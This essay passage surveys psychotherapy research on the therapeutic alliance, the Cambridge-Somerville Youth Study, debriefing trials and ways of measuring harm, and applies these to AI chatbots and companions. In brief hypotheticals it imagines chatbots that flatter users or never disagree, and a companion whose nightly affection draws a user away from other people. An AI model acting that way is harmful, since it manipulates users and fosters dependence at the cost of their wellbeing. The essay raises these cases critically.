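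Finally, some therapists may be better than others at both forming alliances and treating people. *Untangling the Alliance-Outcome Correlation* (Baldwin, Wampold and Imel, 2007) tested this with 331 clients of 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Clients rated the alliance before their fourth session and reported their distress at the start and end of therapy on a scale from 0 to 180. Better alliances went with less distress at the end of therapy, with an overall correlation of −0.24, close to what other studies have found.

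The researchers then split each client's alliance score into the average for that client's therapist and the client's own difference from that average. Clients whose therapist's average was one SD above the typical therapist's finished 5.8 points lower in distress. But among clients of the same therapist, those who gave higher ratings did not do clearly better. Each extra point of alliance was associated with 0.08 points less distress, with an interval from 0.18 points less to 0.02 points more.

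Baldwin and colleagues argue that the alliance can't merely be a result of early improvement. If it were, then among clients of the same therapist, those who improved early would have given higher ratings and also finished better. The argument is fair, but the result doesn't show that the alliance itself helped clients. Therapists with high average alliance ratings may also have chosen better techniques, and the centres did not assign clients to them at random. A later doctoral dissertation by Coyne at the University of Massachusetts Amherst describes the results of the few studies that separate differences between therapists from differences among one therapist's clients as mixed.

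The distinction matters for AI because all the users of one chatbot are, in effect, clients of the same therapist. A company that finds its happiest users are also its least lonely is comparing clients of one therapist, and Baldwin and colleagues found little correlation between alliance and outcome in that comparison. Comparing therapists would mean comparing many chatbots to see whether users do better with those that have higher average alliance scores. Even that could mislead if some chatbots score highly because they flatter users.

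### Comparing people with themselves

A client's personality, therapist and habits in answering questionnaires stay much the same from week to week, so researchers can remove their influence by comparing each client with the same client at other times. This comparison gives a within-person association, which shows whether a client does better after sessions in which their alliance was higher than usual for them. A between-person association instead shows whether clients with a better alliance do better than other clients.

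A correlation across people and a correlation within one person over time can have opposite signs. In *Toward Personalized Psychotherapy* (2020), Zilcha-Mano gives an example from cardiology. People who exercise more have fewer heart attacks, yet a given person is more likely to have one during vigorous exercise than at rest. Someone who knew only the second fact might wrongly advise everyone to stop exercising.

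The largest within-person analysis of the alliance is Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*. It combines 17 datasets from nine countries, with 5,350 clients who rated their alliance and symptoms repeatedly during the first seven sessions. The researchers applied the same equation to every dataset:

next-session symptoms = b0 + b1 × (alliance now) + b2 × (symptoms now) + error

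Before entering the scores in the model, they subtracted each person's own mean and divided the result by that person's own SD. An alliance value of 1 therefore means "one SD better than is usual for this client". The coefficient b1 is how much the next session's symptoms change when the alliance has been one SD better than usual, among sessions that began with similar symptoms. The coefficient b2 is how far unusually bad symptoms carry over to the next session. The starting level, b0, is close to zero because every score is measured from the person's own average.

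In this invented example, a client reports depression on a scale from 0 to 27 at the start of each weekly session and rates the alliance from 1 to 5 at the end.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression at the start | 15 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Alliance at the end | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Her average depression score is 12, with an SD of 3, and her average alliance is 4.0, with an SD of 0.5. At session 3 she arrived one SD more depressed than usual and left with an alliance one SD better than usual. Across the 17 datasets, b1 averaged −0.065 and the carry-over averaged 0.082. The equation predicts that she will arrive at session 4 with depression −0.065 + 0.082 = 0.017 SD above her average, or about 12.05. If she had left session 3 with her usual alliance, the prediction would have been 12.25. The better alliance lowers the prediction by 0.2 points on a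 27-point scale.

Her actual score was 9, so nearly all of her improvement that week came from factors the equation doesn't measure. Researchers can't see an effect this small in a single client and can detect it only because it recurs, on average, across thousands of people (the interval for b1 was −0.092 to −0.038).

The researchers also tested whether symptoms predict the alliance. When clients arrived with symptoms one SD worse than usual, they rated the alliance 0.148 SD lower at the end of that session. Our client arrived at session 4 with symptoms one SD better than usual, which would raise her predicted alliance by about 0.07 points. So feeling better seems to improve the alliance, and a better alliance is followed by slightly milder symptoms.

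The estimated effect of symptoms on the alliance is more than twice that of the alliance on symptoms, but the two estimates aren't directly comparable because they cover different lengths of time. Clients usually reported symptoms just before a session and the alliance just after it, about 50 minutes later. They next reported symptoms about a week after that, and the alliance's effect could fade in that time. One study of panic disorder that Flückiger and colleagues cite measured the alliance both before and after sessions, and found that it rose during each session and fell again before the next. A chatbot that asks for a rating at the end of a conversation may likewise be measuring the relationship when it is strongest for that day or week.

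The researchers describe their result as an upward spiral, in which a better alliance and milder symptoms reinforce each other, but their figures show that the spiral is weak. An alliance one SD better than usual lowers the next session's symptoms by 0.065 SD, which raises the alliance in that session by 0.065 × 0.148, or about 0.01 SD. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because each person's average was based on only about five sessions, and such short series tend to make carry-over between sessions look smaller than it is.

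In the same data, clients with a better alliance in the first seven sessions had fewer symptoms at the end of therapy (a correlation of −0.274, or −0.219 after adjusting for symptoms at the start). This between-person correlation covers whole courses of therapy, while the much smaller within-person figure concerns a single week. A client who trusts her therapist for six months may gain more than a week's fluctuation can show, so the smaller figure doesn't prove that most of the between-person correlation is spurious. But the between-person correlation can't be used to estimate how much a better alliance would help a particular person.

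Comparing people with themselves still leaves a serious problem, because other things in a client's life also change from week to week. Suppose our client got a job offer on the morning of session 3. The offer might have made her enjoy the session more and be less depressed a week later. The equation would count her improvement as an effect of the alliance, even though the job offer caused it.

The within-person link was also stronger among clients whose alliance was generally good and weaker among those with severe symptoms. For a client whose symptoms were one SD worse than the average client's, it shrank from −0.065 to about −0.04. If the same holds for AI users, the most distressed may benefit least from a conversation that leaves them feeling close to the AI.

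### Cause, by-product or precondition

Therapy researchers disagree about why alliance correlates with outcome, and Zilcha-Mano distinguishes three positions. Some researchers think the alliance itself heals, because a client who has rarely been able to trust anyone learns in therapy that trust is possible. Others think the alliance is a by-product of a treatment that is already working. The third position is that the alliance is a precondition. Like an anaesthetic in surgery, it doesn't cure the patient but makes the effective part of the treatment possible.

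She proposes that the alliance has two components. *Trait-like alliance* comes from a person's stable tendency to form good relationships, and *state-like alliance* changes during treatment. She argues that the trait-like part allows other ingredients of therapy to work, while improvements in the state-like part can themselves bring about change. A client who gets on with everyone might start with an alliance score of 4.5 and stay there, having gained little from the relationship itself. A suspicious client who goes from 2.5 to 3.5 would still score lower but might have learned something new about other people.

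In her 2017 review, Zilcha-Mano tabulated eight studies of within-person changes in alliance, with between 45 and 646 participants. All eight found that these changes predicted outcome in at least some of the ratings. But she also cites two studies outside the table in which the alliance did not precede improvement. Zilcha-Mano and Fisher (2022), in *Distinct roles of state-like and trait-like patient–therapist alliance in psychotherapy*, reviewed the research again and still gave state-like and trait-like alliance the same separate roles. They write that the alliance might drive change through its state-like component, and correlations can't support a much stronger claim.

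A further test came from the trial of 100 people with depression who had rated their therapists in advance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two treatments, both meant to improve how they got on with other people. The alliance was the main tool in supportive treatment and more of a background condition for other work in supportive-expressive treatment. *Is Alliance Therapeutic in Itself?* (2022) reports that when a client's alliance rose above its usual level, depression fell more afterwards in supportive than in supportive-expressive treatment.

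So the within-person effect of the alliance seems to depend on how the therapist uses it. The treatment that relied more on the alliance had a stronger link between alliance and improvement, but the two treatments were equally effective overall. Similarly, if felt alliance strongly predicted wellbeing among users of a new companion app, the developer could not conclude from this that the app was better for them than one with a weaker link.

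Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder gives more support to the idea that a good alliance is a precondition for treatment to work. The usual treatment is exposure, in which a client who fears germs might touch a door handle and then not wash. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a systematic review from 2022, found that the alliance predicted improvement in most studies. In three of them, how faithfully clients did their exposure tasks accounted for the whole effect. The recent studies that took the most frequent measurements of alliance and symptoms found no influence of the alliance on symptoms. In this disorder, a good relationship may help mainly by persuading clients to do exposure tasks, which are unpleasant but effective.

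If that is right, whether trust in an AI benefits the user depends largely on what the relationship is for. The woman who has moved to a new city might trust her assistant enough to send the invitation it helped her write, and her trust would then have done some good. If a companion never suggests anything difficult, trust in it can't help the user in this way.

More recent studies have not settled whether a better alliance improves outcomes. A 2025 study of 39 young people with post-traumatic stress disorder, *Therapeutic alliance during trauma focused treatment in adolescent and young adult patients*, found that those with a better alliance improved faster. But the study compared different patients, so stable differences between them could explain the result. Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, followed 54 pairs of clients and therapists in the Philippines for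 eight to ten sessions and separated differences between pairs from changes within them. A better alliance than usual mainly predicted that the same person would rate the next session as better. The evidence that it affected how ill the client was or how much the client had improved was weaker. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a good alliance may predict a person's opinion of the helper better than it predicts the person's health.

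In *Almost 90 Years of Common Factors* (2025), Zilcha-Mano argues that the alliance can have more than one role, even at different times in the same therapy. This view fits the evidence better than any of the three positions alone. Improvement raises alliance ratings, and a good alliance seems to help clients get through difficult tasks. A direct healing effect is plausible, but the week-to-week evidence for it is weak. To measure it properly, researchers would have to change the relationship themselves, as some have done by varying how warmly helpers behave. However, assigning clients in need to a deliberately poor alliance would be unethical.

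### Ruptures and repairs

Research on *ruptures* suggests that the ideal client is not one who rates every session 5 out of 5, even if a better alliance is followed by milder symptoms. A rupture is a disagreement about goals or tasks, or a loss of trust or respect between client and therapist. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* (Zilcha-Mano and Muran, 2024) describes two forms. In withdrawal, the client goes quiet, changes the subject or hides his feelings. In confrontation, he complains about the therapist or tries to take control.

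To repair a rupture, the therapist has to notice it, talk about it openly and find out what the client needed. Sometimes explaining the reason for a task or replacing it is enough. The client who called his thought diary silly was close to a rupture, and his therapist dealt with it by asking what he meant.

Clients who raise an objection and work through the dip in alliance with their therapist could have better outcomes than clients who never object, for two reasons. First, the objection may be correct, in which case the therapy improves. Second, a client who expects people to leave or retaliate when he disagrees learns that the therapist doesn't, and he may then try disagreeing with his wife or employer.

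Zilcha-Mano and Muran cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which repair was related to outcome about as strongly as alliance ratings are. This is again a correlation, and clients who can talk through a quarrel may have been more likely to recover anyway. In a randomized trial that Zilcha-Mano describes, researchers assigned 128 people with personality disorders to one of three treatments, one of which was designed to strengthen the alliance by working on problems within it. All three were equally effective, but fewer people dropped out of the alliance-focused treatment.

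A client's average alliance rating can hide a rupture that was later repaired. Suppose one client rates six sessions at 4.5 each, and another rates them 4.5, 4.4, 3.1, 3.9, 4.6 and 4.8. The second client's average is lower, at 4.2, and measuring the alliance only at the third session would show an even wider gap. Yet the second client ended with the stronger alliance and may have learned more. Baldwin and colleagues found so little connection between alliance and outcome among clients of the same therapist, they suggest, partly because they rated the alliance only once, when some clients may have been in the middle of a rupture.

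When a client's alliance scores stay high, the scores alone can't show whether the relationship has no problems or the client isn't mentioning them. Zilcha-Mano and Muran expect few ruptures among clients who already get on well with others, and recommend repair as the main treatment only for people with severe difficulties in relationships, though nobody has yet tested whether sorting clients this way helps. But Flückiger and colleagues point out that clients who see themselves as too friendly may report a strong alliance out of politeness and keep quiet about what went wrong.

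With chatbots, alliance scores may also stay flat only because the system never disagrees. Ruptures still happen, such as when an assistant refuses a request or forgets something important, or when an update changes a companion's manner overnight. But an instant apology repairs little if the chatbot would have apologised whether or not the user was right. Withdrawal is harder to spot than in a consulting room, because a user who feels hurt can close the app, and the company will record only that the conversation ended.

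### What session-by-session data on AI users would have to contain

Most existing studies of AI users can't support this kind of analysis. The Woebot and Wysa studies have at most two alliance ratings per user, and Kirk and colleagues measured emotional health only at the start and end of their trial. To apply the lagged equation, researchers would need to measure both the relationship and the outcome repeatedly in the same people. Five measurements of each, as in the therapy data, should be the minimum.

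Researchers studying AI users would also have to decide what counts as a session. Therapy clients come once a week, while an AI user may open the app twelve times on a bad day and not at all on a good one. If the questionnaires appear only when people use the app, the data will overrepresent bad days. It would be better to send them at fixed times, such as every evening, even to people who haven't talked to the AI that day. Even spacing would also let researchers compare the effect of the relationship on mood with the effect of mood on the relationship over the same length of time, which the therapy data did not allow.

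Each report should record what else happened that day, including time with other people, quarrels, illness, work, and any change in medication or therapy. This won't capture everything that could affect both the user's mood and her opinion of the AI, but it would capture events such as a job offer. Before people first use the system, researchers should ask what kind of relationship they expect. Otherwise, hopes people already had will look like an effect of the AI.

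Some of the evidence should come from sources other than the user's own reports. With the user's permission, trained readers could go through the conversations and note when the AI disagreed, whether the user withdrew or objected, and how the two resolved it. They could also note which tasks the user took on, and researchers could later ask whether she did them. A friend or relative could occasionally report on how she seems. The records should include the model version and whether its memory was on, because an update can change the AI without the user knowing.

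Researchers also need to keep questioning people after they stop using the AI. In therapy studies, clients with a weak alliance are more likely to drop out, so results from those who remain overstate how good the relationship is on average. People may also stop using an AI because they no longer need it.

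## Experiments on human helping relationships

Researchers can't deliberately give clients a poor alliance, but they can randomly assign some people to a better relationship than usual, or give a helper to some people and not others. Such experiments are much rarer than studies that correlate alliance with outcome, and their results are more mixed.

### A warm acupuncturist

The best-known experimental evidence for warmth comes from medicine. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) studied 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and bowel problems. They randomly assigned a third to a waiting list and gave the rest sham acupuncture twice a week, using needles that retract into the handle instead of piercing the skin. Half of the acupuncture patients had a practitioner who barely spoke to them, and half had a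 warm one.

The reserved practitioners spent less than five minutes on the first meeting and said they had been told not to talk with patients. The warm practitioners spent 45 minutes and asked about the symptoms, how the illness affected the patient's relationships, and what the patient thought had caused it. They also had to be friendly, repeat the patient's words, express sympathy, pause for 20 seconds of thought, and say that they expected the treatment to work. They were not allowed to offer relaxation exercises, CBT or advice on the illness, so none of these could explain why patients improved.

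| After three weeks | Waiting list | Sham acupuncture, reserved practitioner | Sham acupuncture, warm practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Reported moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Average fall in symptom severity (scale of 0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Average rise in quality of life (scale of 0 to 100) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

The warm practitioner added 40 points to the fall in symptom severity, about half an SD of the changes patients reported. Sham needles without the warmth added only 12 points, which could easily be due to chance. Results were similar at six weeks among patients who stayed on sham treatment.

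All these outcomes were self-reported. The nurses who collected the answers did not know which group a patient was in, but the patients knew how their practitioner had treated them, and some may have given favorable answers out of gratitude. Kaptchuk and colleagues point out that no objective measure of the condition's severity was available, so they could not say whether anything had changed in the gut or whether patients were just noticing their symptoms less, which would still benefit someone with a chronic painful illness.

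Patients' reports of improvement can differ greatly from physical measurements, which matters more in an illness like asthma, where a wrong impression can be dangerous. In a small trial published in 2011 by Michael Wechsler, Kaptchuk and colleagues, people with asthma received a real inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture or no treatment on different visits. They reported about equal improvement from the real inhaler and both placebos (45% to 50%, against 21% with no treatment). But the amount of air they could blow out in one second rose by 20% with the real inhaler and by only about 7% in each of the other conditions. The trial varied the treatment rather than the practitioner's warmth.

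Kaptchuk's trial also can't isolate the effect of warmth. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* notes that the warm practitioners also showed competence, for example by mentioning their experience with the treatment. They also gave each patient 40 more minutes of attention than the reserved practitioners did. By week six, 84% of patients with a warm practitioner believed they were having real acupuncture, compared with 56% of those with a reserved one, so belief in the needles may explain part of the later difference between the groups. A published reader response to *Components of placebo effect* adds that the practitioners knew which group each patient was in and could have pressed the blunt needles harder in one group.

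Other research on practitioners' manner is inconsistent. A trial protocol, *Influence of the patient-practitioner interaction context on acupuncture outcomes in functional dyspepsia*, cites a study of acid reflux in which patients improved more after a longer visit. But *Expectancy after the first treatment and response to acupuncture* reports that recent studies have not replicated earlier findings that an empathic consultation predicts how well acupuncture works. A warm helper can probably make people with some conditions feel better for some weeks, but Kaptchuk's trial doesn't show what two years of warmth would do.

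### Training therapists to build the alliance

The closest equivalent in psychotherapy is to train therapists to form and repair alliances, then see whether their clients improve more. These trials have to measure the alliance and symptoms separately, because training could improve only the alliance.

Early trials were very small. In 2006, Paul Crits-Christoph and colleagues trained five therapists in techniques for strengthening the alliance and compared the clients they treated before and after the training. Alliance scores rose by a moderate to large amount, though with so few therapists the rise could have been chance. Depression improved only slightly more than it had before the training, and quality of life improved somewhat more. In 2008, Michael Constantino and colleagues randomly assigned 22 people with depression to either standard cognitive therapy or cognitive therapy with added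 techniques for repairing ruptures in the alliance. Clients who received the added techniques rated the alliance higher, and their depression improved more. This result is encouraging, but each group had only about 11 people.

Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran pooled the available studies in 2018. Across 11 studies, clients whose ruptures were repaired did better (a correlation of 0.29). Across six studies that compared therapists with and without training in repair, the clients of trained therapists did only slightly better (a correlation of 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.30). The second correlation may be smaller because part of the first was not an effect of the repair, or because the training did not teach therapists much.

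Another approach is to show therapists their clients' alliance ratings during therapy. Zilcha-Mano, Roose and colleagues (2019), in *Not Just Nonspecific Factors*, cite evidence that such feedback changes how strongly a rise in a client's alliance predicts later improvement, but this does not show that clients end up better off. In a trial of 547 patients in Chile, Paula Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano found no overall benefit from giving therapists feedback on symptoms, the alliance or both. They concluded that for severely ill patients, feedback that is discouraging may be worse than none.

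These trials may have been too small to detect a realistic effect. Suppose the whole correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome were causal, and training raised the alliance by half an SD. Symptoms would then improve by about 0.5 × 0.278, or 0.14 SD. A trial would need about 800 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. No trial of alliance training comes near that size, so the lack of a clear effect on symptoms is only weak evidence that a better alliance doesn't improve them. Companies with millions of chatbot users could run a large enough trial.

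### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study tested relationships that lasted for years, rather than the few weeks that Kaptchuk's patients knew their practitioners. Researchers have followed the participants into old age. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded the study in 1935 to find out whether a steady adult friend could keep poor boys in two Massachusetts cities out of trouble.

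*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics, including health, intelligence, aggressiveness and home life, and used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. Wartime shortages forced the programme to shrink in 1942. When it dropped a boy, it also dropped his partner from the study, which left 253 pairs.

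The counsellors visited twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, helped them with reading and arithmetic, and gave their families advice. In *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, McCord (1981) adds that over 100 of the boys received medical or psychiatric care and almost half went to summer camp. The other boy in each pair received no special services.

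Three years after the programme ended in 1945, researchers checked court records and found no benefit. Of the original 325 boys in each group, 96 with counsellors and 92 without had appeared in court. In 1956, Joan McCord and her husband William found no significant difference between the groups in crime or alcoholism.

Joan McCord returned to the study in 1975, when the men were in their forties, and eventually located 98% of them. She searched records of crime, death, mental illness and alcoholism, and sent the men questionnaires or interviewed them. In her first report, in 1978, about two thirds of the treated men who answered said the programme had helped them. Her research assistant Richard Parente recalled in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that many had praised their counsellors unprompted. Some told him they would have gone to prison without their counsellors.

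The records did not support this. McCord counted a man as having an undesirable outcome if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Of the treated men, 42% had such an outcome, compared with 32% of the others. By a rough calculation that ignores the pairing, the true difference could be from about 2 to 18 percentage points. Treated men also had more stress-related illness and found their work less satisfying. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the treated men did not do better on any outcome. McCord was so surprised by the results that she redid the whole analysis.

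He also told Freakonomics Radio that longer contact was associated with more damage. That pattern doesn't by itself show that the programme caused the harm, because the coin toss didn't determine how long each boy kept his counsellor. Counsellors may have kept seeing the boys who worried them most for longer. The same problem affects the finding that boys who went to summer camp more than once committed more crimes than those who went once, since counsellors chose who went.

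In 1981, McCord proposed that the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them, and that the men were later disillusioned. She later found more support for the idea that the boys had encouraged each other's bad behaviour at summer camp. A third suggestion is that the boys came to depend on a counsellor and then lost him when the programme closed. The camp explanation hardly applies to someone who talks to a chatbot alone. The other two could apply if an AI companion makes human friends seem inattentive, or if a company shuts the companion down.

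The evidence of harm has some weaknesses. Welsh and colleagues cite the criminologist Denise Gottfredson, who observed that small differences at the start favoured the boys without counsellors on 19 of 20 variables. For example, 31% of the treated boys had an absent father, against 23% of the others. A few boys were also not randomly assigned, mainly because the study kept brothers in the same group. Finally, McCord examined many outcomes. One was repeat offending among men who had committed at least one crime, a comparison that the original pairing does not protect from bias.

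The finding about early death has since weakened. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, traced the participants up to 2017. Eighteen treated men and 14 men in the control group had died before age 40, and mortality did not clearly differ between the groups then or at any later age. This follow-up did not re-examine crime, drinking or mental illness.

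The evidence that the programme failed to help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Many of the men were still grateful for the years of attention, although as far as anyone can tell it did not improve their lives.

### Debriefing after trauma

To prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), many hospitals and emergency services in the 1980s and 1990s offered people a single session of *debriefing* soon after a traumatic event. A counsellor asked them to describe what had happened, what they had thought and felt, and what symptoms they had, and explained that such reactions were normal. One session left hardly any time to form an alliance, but trials of debriefing compared how people felt about being listened to with how they were later, as a study of AI companions would have to do.

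Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs reported one of the longest follow-ups in *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims* (2000). The trial had randomly assigned 106 people in hospital after a road accident to a debriefing of about an hour or to no debriefing. Debriefing had not helped after four months. After three years, the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain, more fear of travelling as a passenger and more money problems than the control group. The difference was clearest among people who had been very distressed at the start, who recovered without debriefing but still had symptoms three years later if they had received it. However, only 61 people took part in the last follow-up, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

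In a Cochrane review, Suzanna Rose and colleagues (2002) combined 15 trials of single-session debriefing. They found that it did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress, and recommended that services stop making it compulsory. In one of the trials, 26% of burn patients who were debriefed had PTSD after 13 months, compared with 9% of those who were not, although the debriefed patients had started with worse burns. As with the youth study, the evidence that debriefing didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

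Some defenders of debriefing object that these trials tested it on injured hospital patients, whereas its inventor designed it for groups of emergency workers, as part of a longer programme. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't support the individual sessions that hospitals were giving. One theory of why debriefing might do harm is that going over the event so soon, and only once, revives the fear without allowing enough time for it to fade. Another is that hearing a professional list symptoms leads people to expect them.

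Two studies also asked participants what they thought of the sessions. Rhonda Small and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,041 Australian women who had given birth by caesarean section, forceps or vacuum extraction to a debriefing with a midwife or to usual care. Nearly all the debriefed women (94%) rated the session as helpful or very helpful. Six months later, 17% of them were depressed, compared with 14% of the women who had no session. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed no sign that the sessions the women had found helpful reduced depression.

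Ingrid Carlier and colleagues (2000) compared Dutch police officers who were debriefed after traumatic incidents with officers who were not. The debriefed officers were highly satisfied with their debriefing, but they had more PTSD symptoms a week after the event. At six months there was no difference. The study did not assign officers at random, so it is weaker evidence than the childbirth trial.

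### Why satisfaction did not reveal the problem

A new mother who rates her debriefing as helpful may be right about the session, since a midwife listened to her for an hour at a bad time and she was glad of it. But she can't know how she would have been without it. Most people recover from a frightening birth anyway, so she may wrongly credit the midwife with her recovery. Similarly, the men in Massachusetts who thought their counsellors had kept them out of prison couldn't have known that the boys without counsellors stayed out of court just as often.

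Attendance is no better evidence that a programme helps. Greg Boyle, a priest who runs a large programme for former gang members in Los Angeles, told Freakonomics Radio that no gang member would walk through the door if the programme didn't help. It may well help, but Cabot's counsellors also kept seeing boys for years. A company could make the same argument about users who open its companion app every night.

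In the debriefing trials, researchers found the problem by giving an ordinary symptom questionnaire, which did not mention the helper, to people with and without the session. The childbirth trial produced its result within six months. The accident trial showed after four months that debriefing wasn't working, but the harm became clear only at three years. The harm was concentrated among the people who had been most distressed at the start, which Mayou and colleagues could see only because they had measured distress before the session.

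No single early measure would have settled the matter in the youth study. Treated boys had faced more criminal charges than untreated boys by 1948 (264 against 216), but had slightly fewer convictions by 1956 (315 against 344). Neither difference was significant. Court records could show within three years that the counselling was failing in its purpose of preventing crime, which was reason enough to change it. But those records would not have included unhappiness at work or heart trouble, and the men were too young for some of the later outcomes to have appeared.

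Researchers could at least have tested McCord's explanations by taking measurements earlier. They could have asked the boys what they expected from life, recorded who they spent time with at camp, and checked on them in the months after their counsellors left in 1945. Researchers studying an AI companion could similarly ask users what they expect of other people, and check on them if they lose access to the app.

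## How therapy research detects harm

The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study were in their forties before anyone found signs that counselling might have harmed them. Therapy researchers now try to detect harm much sooner, often during treatment. They distinguish several kinds of bad result, because each needs different evidence.

### Kinds of bad result

A client *deteriorates* if he is worse at the end of therapy than at the start, whatever the cause. A man whose marriage breaks up during therapy may finish it more depressed than he began, yet he might have been even worse without a therapist. The harm is *iatrogenic* only if the treatment or the helper caused it.

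*Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (Lilienfeld, 2007) gives a provisional list of therapies that may harm the people they treat. A therapy qualified if independent teams had found that it caused harm lasting beyond a temporary worsening. The list included debriefing after trauma and Scared Straight programmes, in which prisoners try to frighten teenagers out of crime. It also included grief counselling for normal bereavement, partly because of a widely quoted figure that 38% of clients would have done better without it. In 2007, Dale Larson and William Hoyt traced that figure to a student dissertation and a statistical method that couldn't support it.

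In *Potentially harmful therapies*, Williams, Botanov and colleagues later checked whether the studies behind the whole list had reported their statistical results correctly, whether their samples were large enough, and whether their data fitted harm better than no effect or a benefit. Some of the therapies appeared harmful, but most of the checks gave ambiguous results. Proving that a therapy does harm seems to be hard, even when many experts suspect it.

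A treatment that works can also have side effects. In The Carlat Report's *Side Effects of Psychotherapy*, Michael Linden limits the term to bad reactions to correctly applied therapy, which excludes mistakes and misconduct. But Linden, Strauß and colleagues, in *Definition und Entscheidungsschritte in der Bestimmung und Erfassung von Nebenwirkungen von Psychotherapie*, acknowledge that researchers have no generally accepted definition. Identifying side effects requires deciding which events to look for, which of them are unwanted, whether the treatment caused them, and whether the therapist carried it out properly.

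*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a 2023 systematic review, describes a trial that shows why these decisions are difficult. It involved people with body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with flaws they see in their own appearance. Early in an online treatment that included exposure exercises, 32% reported more anxiety or lower wellbeing, compared with 13% of people who received supportive therapy. Three months later, this had passed for all but four of the people in the online treatment. One participant found it painful to realise how much time they had spent worrying about their appearance, but became more motivated to change, and few therapists would want to prevent that kind of distress.

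Linden's definition is hard to apply to AI companions because nobody has established what a correct reply is. If a companion encourages a user to stop taking her medication, most people would call that a mistake. If it tells her every night that it missed her, and she starts leaving dinners early to get back to it, her social withdrawal could be a side effect of a product working as its makers intended.

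Dependence on the helper is a separate kind of harm because it can grow while symptoms improve. After a year of therapy, a client may be less depressed but unable to choose a flat without asking her therapist first, and her depression scores would reflect only the improvement.

A treatment can also do harm by taking the place of a better one. *In the Absence of Effects* (Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring, 2019) studied this lost opportunity among 2,118 people who received CBT over the internet. It classified 26.8% as non-responders, whose problems had neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened. Some of these people would probably have stayed the same whatever they did. Others might have recovered with a different treatment, and the programme would have harmed them by taking its place, even though their scores didn't get worse. The same could be true of someone who confides in an AI for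 two years and puts off seeing a doctor.

### How large a change has to be

A depression score can rise by several points just because someone fills in the questionnaire on a bad day. Researchers therefore usually count a person as worse only if the change is larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. They calculate the *reliable change index*, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in its usual form in 1991:

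index = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

The SD is the standard deviation of people's scores before treatment. Researchers often estimate reliability from how closely people's answers agree when they complete the questionnaire twice, rather than from Cronbach's alpha. As with the alliance scores, the SD times √(1 − reliability) is the typical error in one score. The formula includes √2 because both the earlier and the later score contain error. Among people who have not really changed, about 5% would have an index above 1.96 or below −1.96.

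*Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) gives a reliability of 0.84 for the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. With that reliability and an assumed SD of 6, the typical error in one score is 6 × √0.16, or 2.4, and the typical error in the difference between two scores is 2.4 × √2, or 3.4. The smallest reliable change is 1.96 × 3.4, or about 6.7, so a person's score has to change by at least 7 points. A user who goes from 9 to 17 has an index of 2.4 and counts as reliably worse. A user who goes from 9 to 14 has an index of 1.5 and counts as unchanged, although those scores usually indicate mild and moderate depression, respectively.

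The threshold depends heavily on which SD and reliability researchers put into the formula. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) gives a threshold of 14 points for the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), a general measure of distress and functioning scored from 0 to 180. The formula gives 14 points with the SD of people not in treatment (18.57) and Cronbach's alpha (0.93) as the reliability. With the SD of outpatients (24.82) and the agreement between scores three weeks apart (0.84), it gives 28 points. A company could halve or double its apparent rate of harm by choosing different inputs, so researchers should set the threshold before they see the results.

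Some researchers also treat reliable change as clinically important change. McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, objects that the reliable change index only tests whether a person's true change was probably different from zero, and that it misses many people who worsened by less than the threshold. He illustrates this with *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* by Cuijpers and colleagues, which pooled 38 trials and estimated that 6% of young people in therapy and 13% in control groups reliably worsened.

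McAleavey removed the measurement error from the spread of the changes:

true spread = √(observed spread² − error²)

In units of the typical error in a difference, the average improvement in the therapy groups was 2.23 and the observed spread was 2.70. Removing the error leaves a true spread of √(2.70² − 1), or about 2.5. If true changes follow a bell curve with that average and true spread, 19% of the young people in therapy ended up more depressed than they began. The same calculation gives 36% for the control groups.

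These higher figures rely on the bell curve and include people who got only slightly worse. But by either method, deterioration was about half as common with therapy as without it, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than either group's rate.

### Comparing with people who had no treatment

Suppose 8% of people in a treatment group get reliably worse, compared with 6% in the control group. The best estimate is that the treatment caused an excess of 2 percentage points, or one extra case for every 50 people treated. Attributing the whole 8% to the treatment would overstate the excess fourfold.

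Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. With 500 people in each group, there would be 40 cases in one and 30 in the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −1 to 5 percentage points. A trial would need about 2,550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

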